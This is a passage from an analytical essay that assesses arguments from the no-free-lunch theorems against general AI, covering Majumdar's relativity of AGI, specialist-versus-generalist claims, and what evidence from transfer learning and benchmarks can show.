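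Both sides also cite chess. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the champion Magnus Carlsen is good at it only by human standards, because computers play far better. Hassabis finds it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. LeCun says people play chess poorly because they lack the memory and speed to search through possible moves. If he is right, chess is weak evidence about how widely people can learn. The rules fit on a page, and people learn them in an afternoon. People are limited by computation, which the no-free-lunch theorems ignore.

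LeCun and Hassabis disagree less on substance than their exchange suggests. Both accept that finite systems must specialise, and neither thinks the theorem stops machines from matching people. The remaining question is how much breadth one system can have before it performs worse on individual tasks.

### Whether AGI is undefined

A more formal version of the argument is that claims about AGI have no definite meaning until someone names the tasks. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI as a relation among an agent, a family of tasks, a distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. An agent qualifies if it satisfies nine axioms. One axiom, breadth, requires the agent to reach a set score on nearly all tasks drawn from the distribution. Others require it to learn quickly, benefit from earlier tasks and tolerate small changes to a task.

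Majumdar infers from the no-free-lunch theorems that every notion of general learning depends on a distribution over tasks. He then proves that the same agent can count as an AGI under one distribution and not under another. In the proof, one distribution puts all its weight on a task the agent does well, and the other puts all its weight on a task it does badly. He concludes that claims of AGI without a stated distribution are undefined rather than false, and that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are category errors.

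The demand to name the tasks is reasonable, and anyone who defends (d) has to meet it. But Majumdar's claim holds only for absolute performance. The guarantees for (c) and for Schurz's meta-induction are relative to rival methods, so they don't depend on any distribution over tasks.

A claim can also be meaningful even if it depends on a distribution. A vaccine's effectiveness depends on which strains of a virus are circulating, yet doctors can forecast it by assuming roughly the strains they expect. Someone who predicts that machines will do most paid office work by a certain year has also roughly specified a distribution.

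Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile, because an arbitrarily small shift in the distribution can make an agent fail the breadth axiom. His proof gives a weaker result, since an arbitrarily small shift is enough only for an agent that only just meets the axiom's threshold. Suppose the axiom requires success on 95 per cent of tasks and an agent succeeds on 99 per cent. Moving a share η of the weight to a task it always fails raises its failure rate to 0.01 + 0.99η, which exceeds 5 per cent only if η is above about 4 per cent. A theorem about robustness has a similar gap, because it counts any perturbation that harms some of the tasks as a violation, although the axiom explicitly tolerates some failures.

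His last group of results applies Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. He concludes that no procedure can certify AGI without error, including one that the agent runs on itself. He infers that plans for AI systems to improve themselves repeatedly are ill-posed if they rely on such certification.

This rules out a perfect test for all programs, but people rarely need one. If they can draw 10,000 tasks at random from the chosen distribution, they can estimate one agent's success rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. They cannot learn from such a sample how the agent would do under a different distribution.

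### Whether specialists must beat generalists

Arguments against general intelligence often move from the theorems to a different claim, that when capacity is finite, a specialist will beat a generalist at the specialist's own task. Goldfeder and colleagues present the two claims as the same. After citing the theorem, they "frame it differently" by arguing that a system that uses limited energy on a finite set of tasks should outperform one that spreads it over infinitely many, because the second system's energy per task would approach zero.

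Under the no-free-lunch theorems, a specialist's average performance over all problems is exactly the same as a generalist's. The theorems therefore don't favour specialists, and they don't involve energy or capacity. A specialist gains an advantage only when someone chooses a task that suits it, and then the average over all problems no longer applies.

Whether a generalist loses anything depends on how the tasks are related. Suppose two tasks share a target function on three-bit strings, and one provides the labels of five inputs while the other provides the remaining three. A learner that assumes the tasks match and combines the examples knows all eight labels, while a specialist with examples from only one task has to guess the rest. Now suppose the two tasks have opposite labels and nothing indicates which task an input belongs to. Two specialists could then be right every time, while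 any single learner is right half the time on average. The theorems hold in both cases, so they don't show which is more common.

The argument about energy assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. If a system divides 1,000 units of energy equally among 100 unrelated tasks, each task gets ten. But if all the tasks need the same groundwork, which takes 900 units, and each task then takes one more unit, the system can learn all 100 with 1,000 units. A specialist would use 901 units to learn one.

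One version of the claim is true by definition. Among systems that fit a given budget, the one that scores highest on protein folding does at least as well on it as the one with the highest combined score on protein folding and laundry. But the two could score equally on protein folding, and the best system for it might be one that first learned from other data. Goldfeder and colleagues seem to expect something like this, since they recommend that systems acquire generic knowledge from unlabelled data and then specialise.

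So the size of the gap is an empirical question. Goldfeder and colleagues run no experiments, but they cite several kinds of evidence that breadth reduces performance.

One is *negative transfer*, in which training a network on several tasks at once lowers its performance on some of them. This can happen when the tasks push the network's weights in conflicting directions or compete for its limited capacity. They cite a 2017 survey by Sebastian Ruder for this. They also acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, so the evidence supports both of the cases described above.

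They also point to large models that send each input to a specialised part of the network, such as the one William Fedus and colleagues described in 2022. They see this design as evidence that uniform parameters don't serve all inputs well. That may be so, but such a model is still a single model, and it learns from data which part to use. Goldfeder and colleagues say that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry won't match a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization". This exception makes their claim compatible with a single system that is excellent at both.

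Their main example of a specialist is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures with a design and training data chosen for that task. AlphaFold shows how much a specialist can achieve, but its competitors were also methods for proteins, so its success doesn't show what a broader system would have achieved with the same resources.

An argument from computational complexity is more general. Even simple formal versions of planning are intractable in the worst case, so there is no reason to expect a planner that works in arbitrary environments to need little computation. A specialist can exploit the structure of its own environment. The argument is strong against a planner for all environments but weaker against (d), because a broad system can also exploit the structure of each environment it recognises, although recognising it takes computation too.

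Goldfeder and colleagues also cite biological research on trade-offs in which an organism that improves in one niche gets worse in others. According to *Intelligence is not Artificial*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a similar argument in 2017, writing that "superintelligence is a free lunch, and there are no free lunches". He believes that evolution teaches new skills at the expense of old ones. Such trade-offs are common, but Yudkowsky's comparison of human brains with those of other primates is a counterexample to the idea that every gain in one environment requires an equal loss in another that matters. The theorems only require losses on some possible problems.

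Richards bases his doubts on how neural networks perform. He said in 2022 that large language models transferred well to related tasks, but that nobody had convincingly shown transfer to everything one might want. He cited Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many kinds of task, and read its results as showing that training within a domain still helped more than training across all tasks. This is the right kind of evidence because it compares narrow and broad training directly, but it comes from one early model, and the gap might not persist with a different model size or amount of data.

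The evidence on the other side comes partly from the history of machine learning. Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers once used separate hand-designed methods for different kinds of data, such as HOG for image features. Neural networks designed for particular kinds of data replaced these methods, and a single design, the transformer, has since taken over much of those networks' work. Goldblum and colleagues also cite large comparisons from 2014 and 2016 in which some standard methods had above-average accuracy across very diverse datasets.

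Müller, Hollmann and their colleagues, whom Goldblum and colleagues also cite, go further by showing that one trained transformer can do well on many problems. Hollmann and colleagues' model, TabPFN, learned from artificial tables generated by a prior that favours simple causal structures. If each table required its own bias, TabPFN should do badly. Its success suggests that many tables share enough structure for one prior to suit them, although tables are a small part of what (d) covers.

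These findings concern different kinds of generality. A *learning procedure* is general if it produces good systems from many kinds of data, even if each system does only one thing, while a *trained system* is general if it does many things itself. Goldfeder and colleagues' slogan that the AI that folds our proteins should not fold our laundry is about trained systems, and one general learning procedure could produce both specialists.

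Goldfeder and colleagues come close to accepting this. They agree with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods that use growing computing power tend to beat methods built on domain knowledge. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, though they think such a system will still benefit from working only on proteins. Their position on learning procedures, which are the subject of the no-free-lunch theorems, is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' view that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can serve many domains.

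### What broad competence can show

Large AI models now do so many things that some researchers think the question is settled. Chen and colleagues argued in a 2026 *Nature* article that AI already has human-level intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, who cite the article, attribute such claims to confusion about definitions.

No record of successes can refute premise 1, which is a theorem, or show that a model is general in sense (a) or (b). A test can include only tasks that people can specify. Suppose each specification can take up to a megabyte, and each task is a function that gives a yes-or-no answer for every 30-bit input. There are more than a billion such inputs, so by the counting argument for compressible strings, fewer than one in 2^(1,000,000,000) of these functions can be specified in a megabyte. Even a test that included all of those would provide almost no evidence about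 performance on the rest.

If someone instead generated a task by tossing a coin for each label, the test would be unnecessary, because every learner's expected accuracy on the unseen labels would be 50 per cent.

Tests chosen by people are more informative about (d), because they are at least drawn from problems that arise in our world. How informative they are depends on how varied the tasks are and how closely they resemble the training data. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against inferring broad abilities from excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test. It adds that failures on seemingly obvious tasks don't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Majumdar makes the related point that language models' results reflect the prompts, benchmarks and uses that people happen to choose.

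Broad competence also doesn't show whether specialists have an advantage. A large model may beat a small specialist because it had far more data and computing power. If it loses, it might have lost by more to a specialist built with the same resources, or it might have caught up with a little more training on the task. A fair comparison would give both systems the same computing power and data, then vary how many other tasks the generalist has to learn. If its score on the original task fell steadily as tasks were added, Goldfeder and colleagues would be right that breadth reduces performance. A level or rising score would mean that the tasks share enough structure to offset any loss from learning more of them.

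*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises the possibility of a stronger theorem that would show it is very hard to generalise even across the environments that matter. To prove it, someone would have to describe the problems that arise in our world precisely enough to prove something about them, and then show that they have too little in common for one feasible learner to exploit. The no-free-lunch theorems don't provide that description or show that the problems have too little in common.
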